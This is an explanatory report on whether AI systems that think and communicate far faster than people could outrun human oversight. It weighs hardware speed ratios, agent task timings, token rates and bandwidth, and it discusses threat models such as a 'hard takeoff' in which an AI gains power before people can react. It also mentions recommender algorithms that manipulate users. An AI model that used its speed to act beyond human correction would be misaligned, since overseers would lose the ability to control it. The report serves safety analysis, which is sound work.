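# AI systems that communicate faster than humans: whether speed creates a new safety problem, and how to prepare for human-level AI

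## What is the worry, and which kinds of speed does it concern?

The electronic parts that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems change state millions of times more often than human nerve cells fire, and a signal travels more than a million times faster through an optical fibre than through a nerve. AI safety researchers ask whether this gap could leave people unable to supervise the machines they build. The concern predates modern AI. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the prospect of learning machines whose strategies develop too fast for their programmers to follow, in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*.

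The worry became practical once AI systems began to act as well as answer. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and taking actions. It can write and run code, send messages and pass work to other agents while nobody reads along. Oversight means that people, or tools acting for them, watch and judge what such a system does and can correct or stop it, all of which takes time.

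### The argument in five steps

1. Electronic signals are much faster than nerve signals. This is physics, and hardly anyone disputes it.
2. AI systems may therefore think and communicate much faster than people. The "may" matters, because fast parts do not guarantee a fast whole. Two measurements test this step: how much faster than a person an AI system thinks and acts, and how much more AI systems can tell one another than people can.
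3. Oversight works at human speed. People already supervise plenty of machines that are faster than they are, so it needs explaining why a difference in speed would weaken control. It also matters whether technical safeguards could do some of the watching at machine speed.
4. Correction may therefore come too late. The best evidence here is what happened in places where machines had already outrun the people in charge. Those cases also help to settle whether this is a new kind of safety problem or a larger version of an old one.
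5. Safeguards must therefore be ready beforehand. That raises the question of whether preparation depends on knowing when human-level AI will arrive, and then the practical questions: which safeguards engineers have proposed, what governments have done, and whether developers should slow down to leave more time.

Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes the extreme version of the last two steps. In a "hard takeoff", an AI system gains abilities and influence so quickly that it becomes a dominant power before people can properly react, so they have to rely on whatever preparation already exists. Less extreme cases also call for advance preparation. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a large store. An employee can react as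 quickly as any individual would, but the company as an organisation cannot think about the theft in that time. Its managers did that thinking earlier, perhaps over months or years, when they wrote the procedures and arranged for somebody to be standing there. A regulator or a safety team facing a fast AI system would be in much the same position as the store.

### Six different quantities

"Speed" covers at least six quantities that matter to the argument, and a system can do very well on one and badly on another. Treating them as one thing causes a good deal of confusion.

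| Quantity | What it measures | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | How many times per second a component can change state (hertz, Hz) | How often a strobe light flashes |
| Signal speed | How fast a signal travels through a nerve, wire or fibre (metres per second) | Lightning reaches the eye before the thunder reaches the ear |
| Bandwidth | How much information a channel carries per second (bits per second) | A wide pipe fills a bath sooner than a narrow one, even if the water moves equally fast in both |
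| Latency | The delay between sending a signal or request and getting the response | The pause before the other person answers on a satellite call |
| Serial speed | How fast one system gets through steps that must follow one another | One baker making one loaf: mix, let it rise, bake |
| Throughput | How much work is finished per unit of time, counting all copies working in parallel | How many loaves a bakery with ten ovens turns out in a day |

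People confuse bandwidth and latency more often than any other pair. A van carrying a thousand 20-terabyte disks on a one-day drive moves nearly two trillion bits per second, which is excellent bandwidth, but getting a reply to a one-word question by van would take two days.

Serial speed and throughput also come apart, and this pair matters more for oversight. Ten ovens do not bake a single loaf any sooner. The reading guide makes the same point about looking up a fact online: a person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Computer scientists have a formula for this, Amdahl's law, which Sotala applies to digital minds. If a fraction $f$ of a job can run in parallel, then $n$ processors speed it up by a factor of

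$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/n}$$

If 90% of a job can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it about 9.9 times faster. No number of processors can make it more than ten times faster, because the remaining 10% has to happen in order. Extra processors also let a system take on a larger problem, or weigh more considerations, in the same amount of time. A company that runs a million copies of an AI model therefore gains a lot of throughput, but may gain no serial speed.

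Even a small advantage in serial speed adds up. Sotala estimates that a mind 10% faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than an extra month of thinking each year.

### Bostrom's hardware figures

The numbers that most writers quote for the first step come from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. Bostrom compares two of the six quantities:

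- Switching rate: neurons peak at about 200 Hz, against about 2 GHz (two billion per second) for a modern microprocessor. The ratio is ten million.
- Signal speed: nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, roughly the pace of a very fast train. Electronic processors can communicate optically at the speed of light, 300 million metres per second. The ratio is 2.5 million, or a bit under two million at the speeds that light reaches inside real optical fibre.

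Neither ratio measures how much faster a computer *thinks*. The brain makes up for its slow neurons by using somewhat fewer than 100 billion of them at once. Bostrom points out that anything the brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred operations in sequence, and perhaps only a few dozen. Recognising a friend's face that quickly must therefore take few sequential steps, with a great many neurons working in parallel. A computer that needs millions of sequential operations to do the same job loses most of its ten-million-fold speed advantage.

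How much of the lead survives depends on the software, but some writers think a lot of it could. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calculates that a machine would still be 10,000 times faster if it needed a thousand transistor steps for each firing of a neuron. This is an estimate of what physics permits, not a measurement of present systems.

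Bostrom calls a mind that did realise such a lead a speed superintelligence: a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, only much faster, where "much" means at least several factors of ten. The simplest example would be an emulation, a working computer model of a human brain, on fast hardware. In a passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces, Bostrom imagines one running at 10,000 times human speed. It reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. When a friend drops a teacup, it watches the cup sink towards the carpet for several hours. (That is a little generous. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which comes to 75 minutes at that speed.)

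Nobody has built anything like this, and today's AI systems are not sped-up brains. They do some human tasks far faster than people but cannot do others. Bostrom also separates speed from two other ways a system might surpass people. A collective superintelligence would consist of many smaller intellects and would do best on work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence would solve problems that people cannot solve at any speed. The speed argument depends only on speed, although a real system could well have some of all three advantages.

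### Why signal speed also limits size

Signal speed affects how large a thinking system can be as well as how fast it can run. To show this, Bostrom calculates how big a brain or a computer could be if a signal had to make a round trip between any two parts of it within 10 milliseconds. The calculation also appears on the AI Impacts page.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds leaves 5 milliseconds each way. At 120 metres per second, a nerve signal covers 0.6 metres in that time, so the two most distant points can be no more than 0.6 metres apart. A sphere of that diameter has a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres, or 110 litres. For an electronic system, take signals at 70% of the speed of light, about what optical fibre allows. In 5 milliseconds they cover some 1,050 kilometres, and a sphere that wide has a volume of about $6.1 \times 10^{17}$ cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet. In general,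 for signal speed $v$ and round-trip time $t$, the largest volume is

$$V = \frac{4}{3}\pi\left(\frac{vt}{4}\right)^3$$

The difference is so large because volume grows with the cube of signal speed. The electronic signal is about 1.75 million times faster than the nerve signal, and cubing that gives roughly $5 \times 10^{18}$, hence Bostrom's "eighteen orders of magnitude". The 10-millisecond delay is only illustrative, since doubling it would make both volumes eight times larger and leave their ratio unchanged.

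A human brain takes up a little over one litre, and there seems to be plenty of room for a larger one, though slow nerve signals would limit how it could work. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres per second at most. Many fibres are far slower, and delays within the central nervous system can reach 100 milliseconds. A much bigger brain would have either longer delays between its parts or parts that work more independently.

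Computers face the same trade-off at a vastly larger scale. Developers can use fast signals to make a system quicker or bigger, but the bigger it is, the longer signals take to cross it. The dwarf-planet calculation also implies that computing sites as far apart as Paris and Berlin could exchange a question and an answer within 10 milliseconds over a direct enough cable. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* (2015) considers a more extreme case. Light needs about 0.04 seconds to cross a planet with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, so a computer of that size could act as a single unit only about 25 times per second, which is slower than one of Bostrom's neurons. Its individual parts could still run at full speed.

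### What "human-level" means

Human-level AI can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for roughly the same thing. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom does not count the scientific community as a whole as a superintelligence, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it.

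The definition of human-level AI is contentious because it leaves the terms of the comparison unclear. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) notes that people differ enormously in ability, education and access to tools, so "human" does not set a single standard, and that nobody has agreed on the set of tasks or on how much time and computing power a fair comparison would allow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) surveys definitions that include doing most economically valuable work at or above human level, matching the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, and having the breadth of a well-educated adult. Matching the best professionals is a far higher bar than having the breadth of a well-educated adult, so two people can agree about everything an AI system can do and still disagree about whether it has reached human level.

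Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) offer one of the more careful proposals for comparing AI with human abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention, and would compare an AI system on each with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system might beat the median adult on all ten, or on eight while failing badly on the other two. They treat response speed separately, since it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want evaluators to measure it throughout. Treating speed separately seems right for this report, because a human-level system can be slow and a system well short of human level can still act faster than anyone can follow.

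Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that it does. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego summarises their evidence in three tiers: adequate conversation, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues count the first two as met and do not require the third. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high scores on known tests are not the flexible competence in new situations that "AGI" originally meant. The two sides disagree more about what results would show human-level intelligence than about the results themselves.

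Company leaders joined in after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, both said that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. It also collects Astra's scores, which vary widely:

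- 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems
- 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software
- 41.4% on AutomationBench

Percentages from different tests are not directly comparable, because one test may be harder than another. What an AI system can do also depends on the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, the same model, Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

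As of December 2026, AI systems are still better than nearly everyone at some tasks and worse than most adults at others. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern across all the systems it measured, including Google's Gemini 3 models, which newer ones have since replaced. The systems were strongest in language, general knowledge and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions, practical reasoning about means and ends, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight.

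For the speed argument, whether a system is called AGI matters less than whether it can do a particular task well enough to work unsupervised, and how quickly. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, told the journalist George Musser that Astra did only things Goertzel could do alone, but did them faster.

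## How much faster than a person does an AI system think and act?

Ordinary AI services in 2026 produce text 10 to 30 times as fast as people speak, and the quickest a few hundred times as fast or more. On whole tasks, where the system also has to click on things, wait for programs to respond and correct its mistakes, the measured speed is usually about ten times a person's or less. Much larger figures also circulate. The best known, 10,000 times, is an estimate of what hardware could allow.

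### Where the 10,000 comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares, as mentioned earlier, allow a computer a thousand transistor operations for each neural spike (one firing of a neuron). With a billion operations per second against a hundred spikes, that leaves

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{100 \times 1{,}000} = 10{,}000$$

In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, the figure of 1,000 is the number of steps in series, not the number of transistors that stand in for a neuron. The supplement supposes that hundreds of transistors represent how strongly a neuron is firing, and that they have to change state 1,000 times in a row because 999 interactions alter the spike along its route. Adding more transistors side by side would make such a machine larger but not slower.

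The thousand steps cover only the information that a spike passes on, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists have no agreed figure for that computation, and say only that they would be surprised if it took well over a thousand steps in series. The estimate also assumes that somebody has worked out how to make a computer do human-style thinking.

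### Erdil's objection

The AI researcher Ege Erdil, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, argues that a chip's clock rate reveals very little about the speed of the AI model running on it. Most models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), whose clocks tick about once per nanosecond. Hardly anything useful happens in one tick. Erdil works through the case of Nvidia's A100, a GPU with a clock of 1.41 GHz:

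- Reading from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next level takes 200 to 350.
- A matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds however small it is. That is over 6,000 ticks.
- A multiplication large enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds, or 141,000 ticks.
- A typical large model has around 100 layers, with at least two multiplications in each. They have to happen in order, because every layer works on the output of the one before. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds.

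After those 20 milliseconds, the model has produced one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It needs each token before it can start the next, so it generates about 50 tokens per second, and each one takes about 28 million clock ticks.

Erdil thinks total computation is a better comparison than speed, because the chip can serve many users during the same 20 milliseconds. He takes the brain to do the equivalent of $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations per second, about as many as one of Nvidia's later H100 chips. A language model of the time needed $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ operations per token, so a brain's worth of computation could have run it at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He concludes that those models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

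Several readers disagreed, including an engineer who works on AI chips. The engineer proposed giving every connection in a neural network its own multiplier circuit, so that no calculation has to wait for another to free up a circuit. A network with 175 billion connections would then need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100, and the engineer estimated that it would run about a million times faster than the brain. Erdil replied that a single chip with $10^{15}$ multipliers would cover roughly two square kilometres, and that the time light takes to cross a kilometre would limit its clock to about 300,000 ticks per second. The engineer suggested spreading the circuits over some 10,000 smaller chips joined by optical links, but conceded that nobody is likely to build this while the same silicon earns more serving many users at lower speeds.

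Another reader compared power densities. A desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01. Engineers usually make a circuit faster by putting more power through it, so silicon might run the brain's computations far faster than the brain does, if it can run them at all. Like Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, this one depends mostly on the assumption that it can.

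A third reader defended the more modest claim that some future AI system will do everything a good startup founder does, 10 to 100 times faster, except where it has to wait for other people. Erdil called this too ill-defined to be true, and expected that if something like it happened, the reason would be throughput or better software. He also denied that AI is always faster once it can do a task, citing chess in 1997, when programs on home computers could match the best players only with vastly more thinking time.

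Erdil seems right that thinking speed cannot be inferred from clock rate, and his arithmetic is sound for the models of that period. It does not refute the 10,000-fold estimate, which concerns machines that nobody has built. His figure of 50 tokens per second assumes that the operator wants to keep an expensive chip busy, so it is not a physical limit. If every multiplication took the minimum 4.5 microseconds, the 200 needed for each token would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model would generate about 1,100 tokens per second. Large multiplications cannot finish that quickly on a single A100, but other hardware can get closer.

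### How many words per second?

A token averages about three quarters of an English word, and people speak at about 150 words per minute, or 2.5 per second. A service that generates 100 tokens per second therefore produces about 75 words per second, which is about 30 times as fast as speech. For any other service, the multiple is the number of tokens per second times 0.3.

The speeds of ordinary services in 2026 are close to Erdil's figure. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 52.8 tokens per second, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* lists the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 78.1. The independent tester Artificial Analysis measured Claude Fable 5.1 at 69. Anthropic says the next version, Fable 5.2, is up to 30% faster, which would bring it up to about 90 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*).

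Premium services are much faster. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, 14 times its standard speed. A version of GPT-6 Astra followed at the end of September, with speeds of up to 300 tokens per second according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*最高每秒 300 个词元*, 2026). The chip maker Cerebras (2026) reports more than 4,400 tokens per second on its newest machine, but with GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller and less capable model.

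| Model and service | Tokens per second | Words per second | Multiple of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 53 | 40 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, standard | 69 | 52 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, standard | 78 | 59 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | 300 | 225 | 90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 560 | 225 |
| GPT-OSS-120B on Cerebras CS-4 | 4,400 | 3,300 | 1,320 |

The gap between standard and premium services comes largely from memory. AI Central's *Cerebras* explains that a chip must fetch the model's parameters, the numbers that developers set during training, for every token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token. If each takes up one byte, generating 78 tokens per second for a single user requires moving 3.8 trillion bytes per second, and the arithmetic circuits are idle much of the time. Cerebras makes chips about 21 centimetres across, with 44 gigabytes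 of very fast memory on the same piece of silicon as the processors. According to AI Central, this kind of memory is roughly 1,000 times as fast as the stacked memory beside a GPU, but it is far bulkier and more expensive.

GPUs can also run faster than they usually do. According to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), software optimisation makes Astra's Ultrafast mode, which runs on Nvidia GPUs, up to eight times as fast as the standard mode. Given the 300 tokens per second above, this implies a standard speed of only about 38 tokens per second, or 11 times the speed of speech.

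Customers pay more for faster output. Astra Ultrafast costs $300 per million tokens of output for shorter inputs, so one copy writing continuously at full speed would cost about $324 per hour. Fable 5.2 is cheaper to speed up. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that customers can pay double to make it 2.5 times faster, which would be around 220 tokens per second.

Speech is only a rough measure of thought, because people think things they never say and current models usually write out long reasoning before they answer. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1, even on its lowest effort setting, took 2.27 seconds to produce the first token of an answer, which would be a noticeable pause in conversation. The amount of thinking behind each token also varies. Erdil points out that random tokens are very easy to generate quickly, and that GPT-4 took longer per token than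 the weaker GPT-3.5. The time a system takes to finish something useful is a better measure.

### How long whole tasks take

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compares people and agents on the same tasks. Where both succeeded, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times faster. They also took 96.4% fewer actions, or about one for every 28 that a person took. These figures imply that the agents finished sooner because they needed far fewer actions, even though each action took about three times as long as a person's on average. The actions are not directly comparable, since one may be a whole program and another a single click.

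METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives much the same explanation. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, finds agents typically "several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete. They can often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up, and many of them also write code faster. The people in METR's comparison are skilled but new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would probably narrow the gap. (The time horizons in the title measure how long a task takes a human expert, and so how difficult it is. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not spend two hours working.)

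OpenAI's own figure is a bit higher. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was 11 times faster than professionals on OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers well-specified work from 44 occupations. The model's work was as good as the professionals' or better in 70.9% of cases, and worse in the rest.

AI systems are slower when they operate ordinary software through a screen, mouse and keyboard. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed many agents on identical virtual machines. On OSWorld, a set of fairly short tasks, GPT-6 Astra at a low effort setting took about 90 seconds per task and scored 90.8%. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, at high effort, it took 914 seconds (about 15 minutes) per task and scored 75.0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives roughly 40 minutes for OSWorld 2.0, based on simulated delays, so the time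 evidently depends a lot on the set-up.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sorts the tasks by how long a skilled user would need: under 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, or more than two hours. For tasks in the middle group, an agent that takes 15 minutes is two to eight times faster than a person, and one that takes 40 minutes is anywhere from a little slower to three times faster. The comparison is rough because both agent times are averages over tasks of every length, but it provides no evidence that agents are hundreds of times faster than people.

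Aggarwal and colleagues also show that a typical set-up takes two or three seconds to return a new picture of the screen after each click or keystroke. They built a version that returns it within 2 to 28 milliseconds, and found that the faster connection could make an agent slower overall. Developers had not trained the models to work at that pace. In one case, Astra opened a "Save As" window and got a screenshot from before the window had appeared. It then waited, and requested the next screenshot 5.8 seconds after the first.

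Thinking less can also make a system slower. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older Google model, averaged 492 seconds per OSWorld task on low effort and 268 on medium. It generated over two and a half times as many tokens on medium (4,125 against 1,598), but needed 32.5 steps instead of 56, because on low effort it kept repeating actions that did not work. Even on medium, it averaged only 15 tokens per second, far below the generation speed of any service in the table, so most of the 268 seconds must have gone on something other than generating tokens.

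### What happens when only part of the work gets faster

Amdahl's law, introduced earlier for extra processors, applies to any job in which only one part speeds up. Here, $f$ is that part's share of the original time, and $n$ is how many times faster it runs.

Suppose a project takes ten days, nine of them spent on work that an AI system does 1,000 times faster and one spent waiting for a manager's approval. The AI system cuts the nine days of work to 13 minutes, but the approval still takes a day, so the project finishes about 10 times faster. A system that did the work a million times faster would save only about 13 more minutes.

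By the same calculation, a premium service that generates tokens 14 times faster speeds up a whole task by a factor of 1.9 if the agent spends half its time generating tokens, and by a factor of 6.1 if it spends 90% of its time doing so. Harris says quick responses matter most to an agent that repeatedly writes code, runs it, checks the result and decides what to do next, because it saves a little time on every round. OpenAI describes researchers who used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, but who can now sometimes get through several rounds in a working day with Ultrafast.

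The time people spend checking an agent's work also counts towards the total time a task takes. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* cautions that people may still need to verify what agents produce. If an agent does an hour's work in six minutes and a person then spends 15 minutes checking it, the speed advantage falls from tenfold to less than threefold.

### What more copies can and cannot do

Running more copies of a model doesn't make each copy faster, but together they can do far more work in the same time. In an experiment that Anthropic described in November 2026, Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subagents (copies working under its direction) for eight days and produced a working operating system that starts up on a laptop. If a thousand copies had run the whole time, they would have done about 22 years of agent work. This took only eight days because much of the writing, testing and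 reviewing could happen at once.

METR uses this distinction to decide what counts as a long task. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people or AI copies could each take one and finish within the hour. Debugging a complicated system counts as one long task, because each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A thousand copies might try different repairs at once, but they would still have to finish the first round before starting the second.

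The critical path of a computation is the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, illustrates it with addition. One processor needs 1,023 steps to add 1,024 numbers. With enough processors, all the pairs of numbers can be added at the same time, then pairs of the results, and so on, which takes only 10 rounds. Calculating how three stars move under one another's gravity can't be divided up like this, because each position depends on the previous ones. Adding processors can't make a computation faster than its critical path allows, but a better method sometimes shortens the path. The fast Fourier transform, for example, cut the work of splitting a signal into its frequencies from about $N^2$ steps to about $N \log N$, or roughly 50,000 times fewer steps for a million data points.

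### The limits that physics sets

Sandberg finds that computation could become much faster. Molecular machinery would start to break up above about $10^{15}$ changes of state per second, and he places present computers around five orders of magnitude below the hard limits on switching speed. Communication can hardly get faster, because signals already travel at or near the speed of light. The trade-off between size and speed also applies inside a single computer, where parts that exchange signals every nanosecond must be within about 30 centimetres of one another.

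Over longer distances, a fast mind would notice the delays. A signal takes about 0.1 seconds to travel halfway round the world through optical fibre. To a mind a million times faster than ours, that would feel like 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. At 10,000 times human speed, it would feel like 17 minutes. Current systems are closer to ten times human speed on whole tasks, and at that speed the delay would feel like one second.

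Machinery is even slower. In the half second a robot arm takes to reach for a cup, a two-gigahertz processor runs through a billion clock cycles. Smaller moving parts respond faster, so Sandberg expects fast computation to favour small systems. Speed also limits sensors. A camera that takes pictures a thousand times more often collects a thousandth of the light in each, and at high enough speeds random noise obscures the image.

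Waiting for information also limits speed. A trial that follows patients for a year takes a year, however quickly a computer can analyse the results. A system could decide earlier, but on less evidence, and Sandberg suggests that when computers are fast, the real limit on the speed of a decision may be how much uncertainty people will accept. Sometimes extra speed stops mattering. A car's airbag controller has 15 to 30 milliseconds after a crash begins to decide whether to fire the airbag. Electronics could already do this in the early 1970s, and since then faster chips have mostly made the decision more sophisticated.

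Work that stays inside a computer avoids most of these delays. Proving theorems, searching software for flaws and writing code that a machine can test automatically don't require a robot arm or a year of waiting, so faster generation should speed them up more than almost any other work. The slowest remaining step is often waiting for a person. If someone took ten seconds to approve an action, the wait would feel like about 28 hours to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed.

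## How much more can AI systems tell one another than people can?

A 400-gigabit network link carries about ten billion times as much information per second as human speech. AI systems mostly talk to each other in text, which uses very little of that capacity. Researchers have built small teams of models that pass on their internal states instead of words. On average, these teams finish about two to nine times faster than teams that use text, and they usually score somewhat better.

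### How much people can say in a second

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The harder a word is for the listener to guess, the more bits it carries, so anyone who measures speech in bits has to decide how well the listener can guess.

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 people reading aloud in 17 languages, using texts with much the same meaning in each. They counted syllables per second, leaving out pauses. They also used large collections of written text to estimate how many bits a syllable carries, given the syllable before it in the same word. The estimates range from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. Speakers of languages with less informative syllables talk faster, so the languages convey information at similar rates, averaging about 39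 bits per second with a standard deviation of about 5.

In *Living Together*, the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2017) uses a higher figure of 60 bits per second, a 1998 estimate of the most that people can manage by talking or reading.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate only 10 bits per second, but their figure covers human behaviour as a whole. They count the bits needed to pick out what a person did from everything the person could have done in a given time. A fast typist, for example, makes ten keystrokes per second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it makes no difference to the text.

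| Activity | Bits per second | What counts as information |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 | Digits recalled correctly |
| Typing English | 10 | Letters, allowing for how predictable English is |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 | Which of its possible arrangements the cube is in |
| Listening to a talk in English | 13 | Words, with the same allowance |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 | The order of the cards |
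| Reading English | 28 to 45 | Words on the page |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 | Syllables, with a smaller allowance |
| Talking or reading, Lawrence's figure | 60 | Language at its fastest |

The estimates that people speak at 39 bits per second and listen at 13 differ mostly in how much they allow for guessing what comes next. Zheng and Meister use one bit per letter, or about five bits per word, because a reader can predict the next letter from everything that came before. Coupé and colleagues let the listener use only the previous syllable, so they count more information in each word. Lawrence's teaching notes, *The New World*, use 12 bits per word, which comes to 32 bits per second at 160 words per minute. The same speech can therefore count as 13, 32 or 39 bits per second, but a factor of three matters little in a comparison with machines that are billions of times faster.

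The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei raises a different reservation in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025). He considers the findings on conscious tasks airtight, but thinks that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. That seems right for the brain as a whole, but it makes little difference to communication, because people can't use the muscle control involved in walking to explain a plan to a colleague.

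Counting bits also understates how much people convey. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that a short sentence can call up a great deal of knowledge that speaker and listener already share. For example, a surgeon who says "again" to a nurse they have worked with for ten years sends very few bits but may be asking for something quite complicated.

Elon Musk says one purpose of his company Neuralink is to let people communicate faster through a brain implant, because he thinks fingers are too slow for people to keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would work as well. Jiang is less categorical. An implant can bypass damaged nerves and reduce errors, and nobody has measured whether the brain produces plans or meanings faster than people can express them. But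 a person would still have to choose which decoded thoughts to send, and Jiang expects that choice to limit the rate more and more as implants improve.

### Lawrence's embodiment factor

Lawrence compares how much a mind can work out with how much of it the mind can pass on:

$$\text{embodiment factor} = \frac{\text{computing power}}{\text{communication bandwidth}}$$

For a desktop computer of 2017, Lawrence divides the 10 billion operations it performs per second by the billion bits it can communicate per second and gets about 10. For a person, he divides $10^{18}$ operations per second by about 100 bits per second (his estimate of 60, rounded up) and gets $10^{16}$. People can share only a tiny part of what goes on in their heads, and Lawrence calls an intelligence with this limit "locked in".

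The human value is uncertain because $10^{18}$ is an estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain. With the $10^{15}$ that Erdil assumes for both a brain and an H100 chip, the human factor falls to $10^{13}$. An H100 also represents AI hardware better than a desktop computer does, and with one 400-gigabit link it would have a factor of 2,500. The human factor would still be four billion times larger, entirely because people communicate more slowly, since the brain and the chip are assumed to have equal computing power. The ratios depend on the assumptions, but people are far more locked in either way.

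Lawrence thinks that because people can tell one another so little, they have come to put a lot of effort into modelling what others know, want and intend. In one of his examples, someone comes home to a partner whose mother is seriously ill, and goes straight to the kitchen to make the partner's favourite hot drink. The partner hears the kettle and understands. Two computers wouldn't need to guess at each other's state, because each could copy its own to the other.

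Computers can also take in large amounts of data about people very quickly. Lawrence worries about the algorithms that select advertisements and news, which learn from millions of choices what makes people click. He calls them System Zero because they act on people below the level of both fast, unconscious thinking, which psychologists call System 1, and deliberate thinking, which they call System 2. They give people what they want at that moment, which may be very different from what they aspire to. He concludes that people should fear non-sentient intelligence, not sentient intelligence. One of his remedies is to give machines a kind of self-awareness so that they can explain their decisions in terms people understand.

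The argument shows that a system can do harm at scale without being sentient, but it gives much less reason to think that a sentient system would be safe. The rest of the speed argument doesn't require sentience either. Lawrence was writing about the recommendation software of 2017, whereas current language models produce written explanations of their behavior, although these may be incomplete or wrong.

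### Hinton's argument about identical copies

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks bandwidth gives AI a decisive advantage in learning. The argument in Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, goes as follows:

1. A neural network keeps what it has learned in its weights, the parameters that set the strength of its connections. Digital hardware is exact enough for thousands of machines to run the same network with the same weights.
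2. Each copy studies different data and calculates how its own weights should change.
3. The copies send each other these changes and take the average.
4. Every copy applies the average, and so gains something from data that only the others have seen.

People can't copy connection strengths from one brain to another, because no two brains have the same wiring and a strength from one would be meaningless in another. A teacher has to produce words and actions that a student learns to imitate, which is slow. According to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton said in a 2025 lecture that digital systems are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information.

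Suppose a model has a trillion weights and uses 16 bits for each. To send all of them, or a change to each one, takes $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. Over a 400-gigabit link, that requires

$$\frac{1.6 \times 10^{13}}{4 \times 10^{11}} = 40 \text{ seconds}$$

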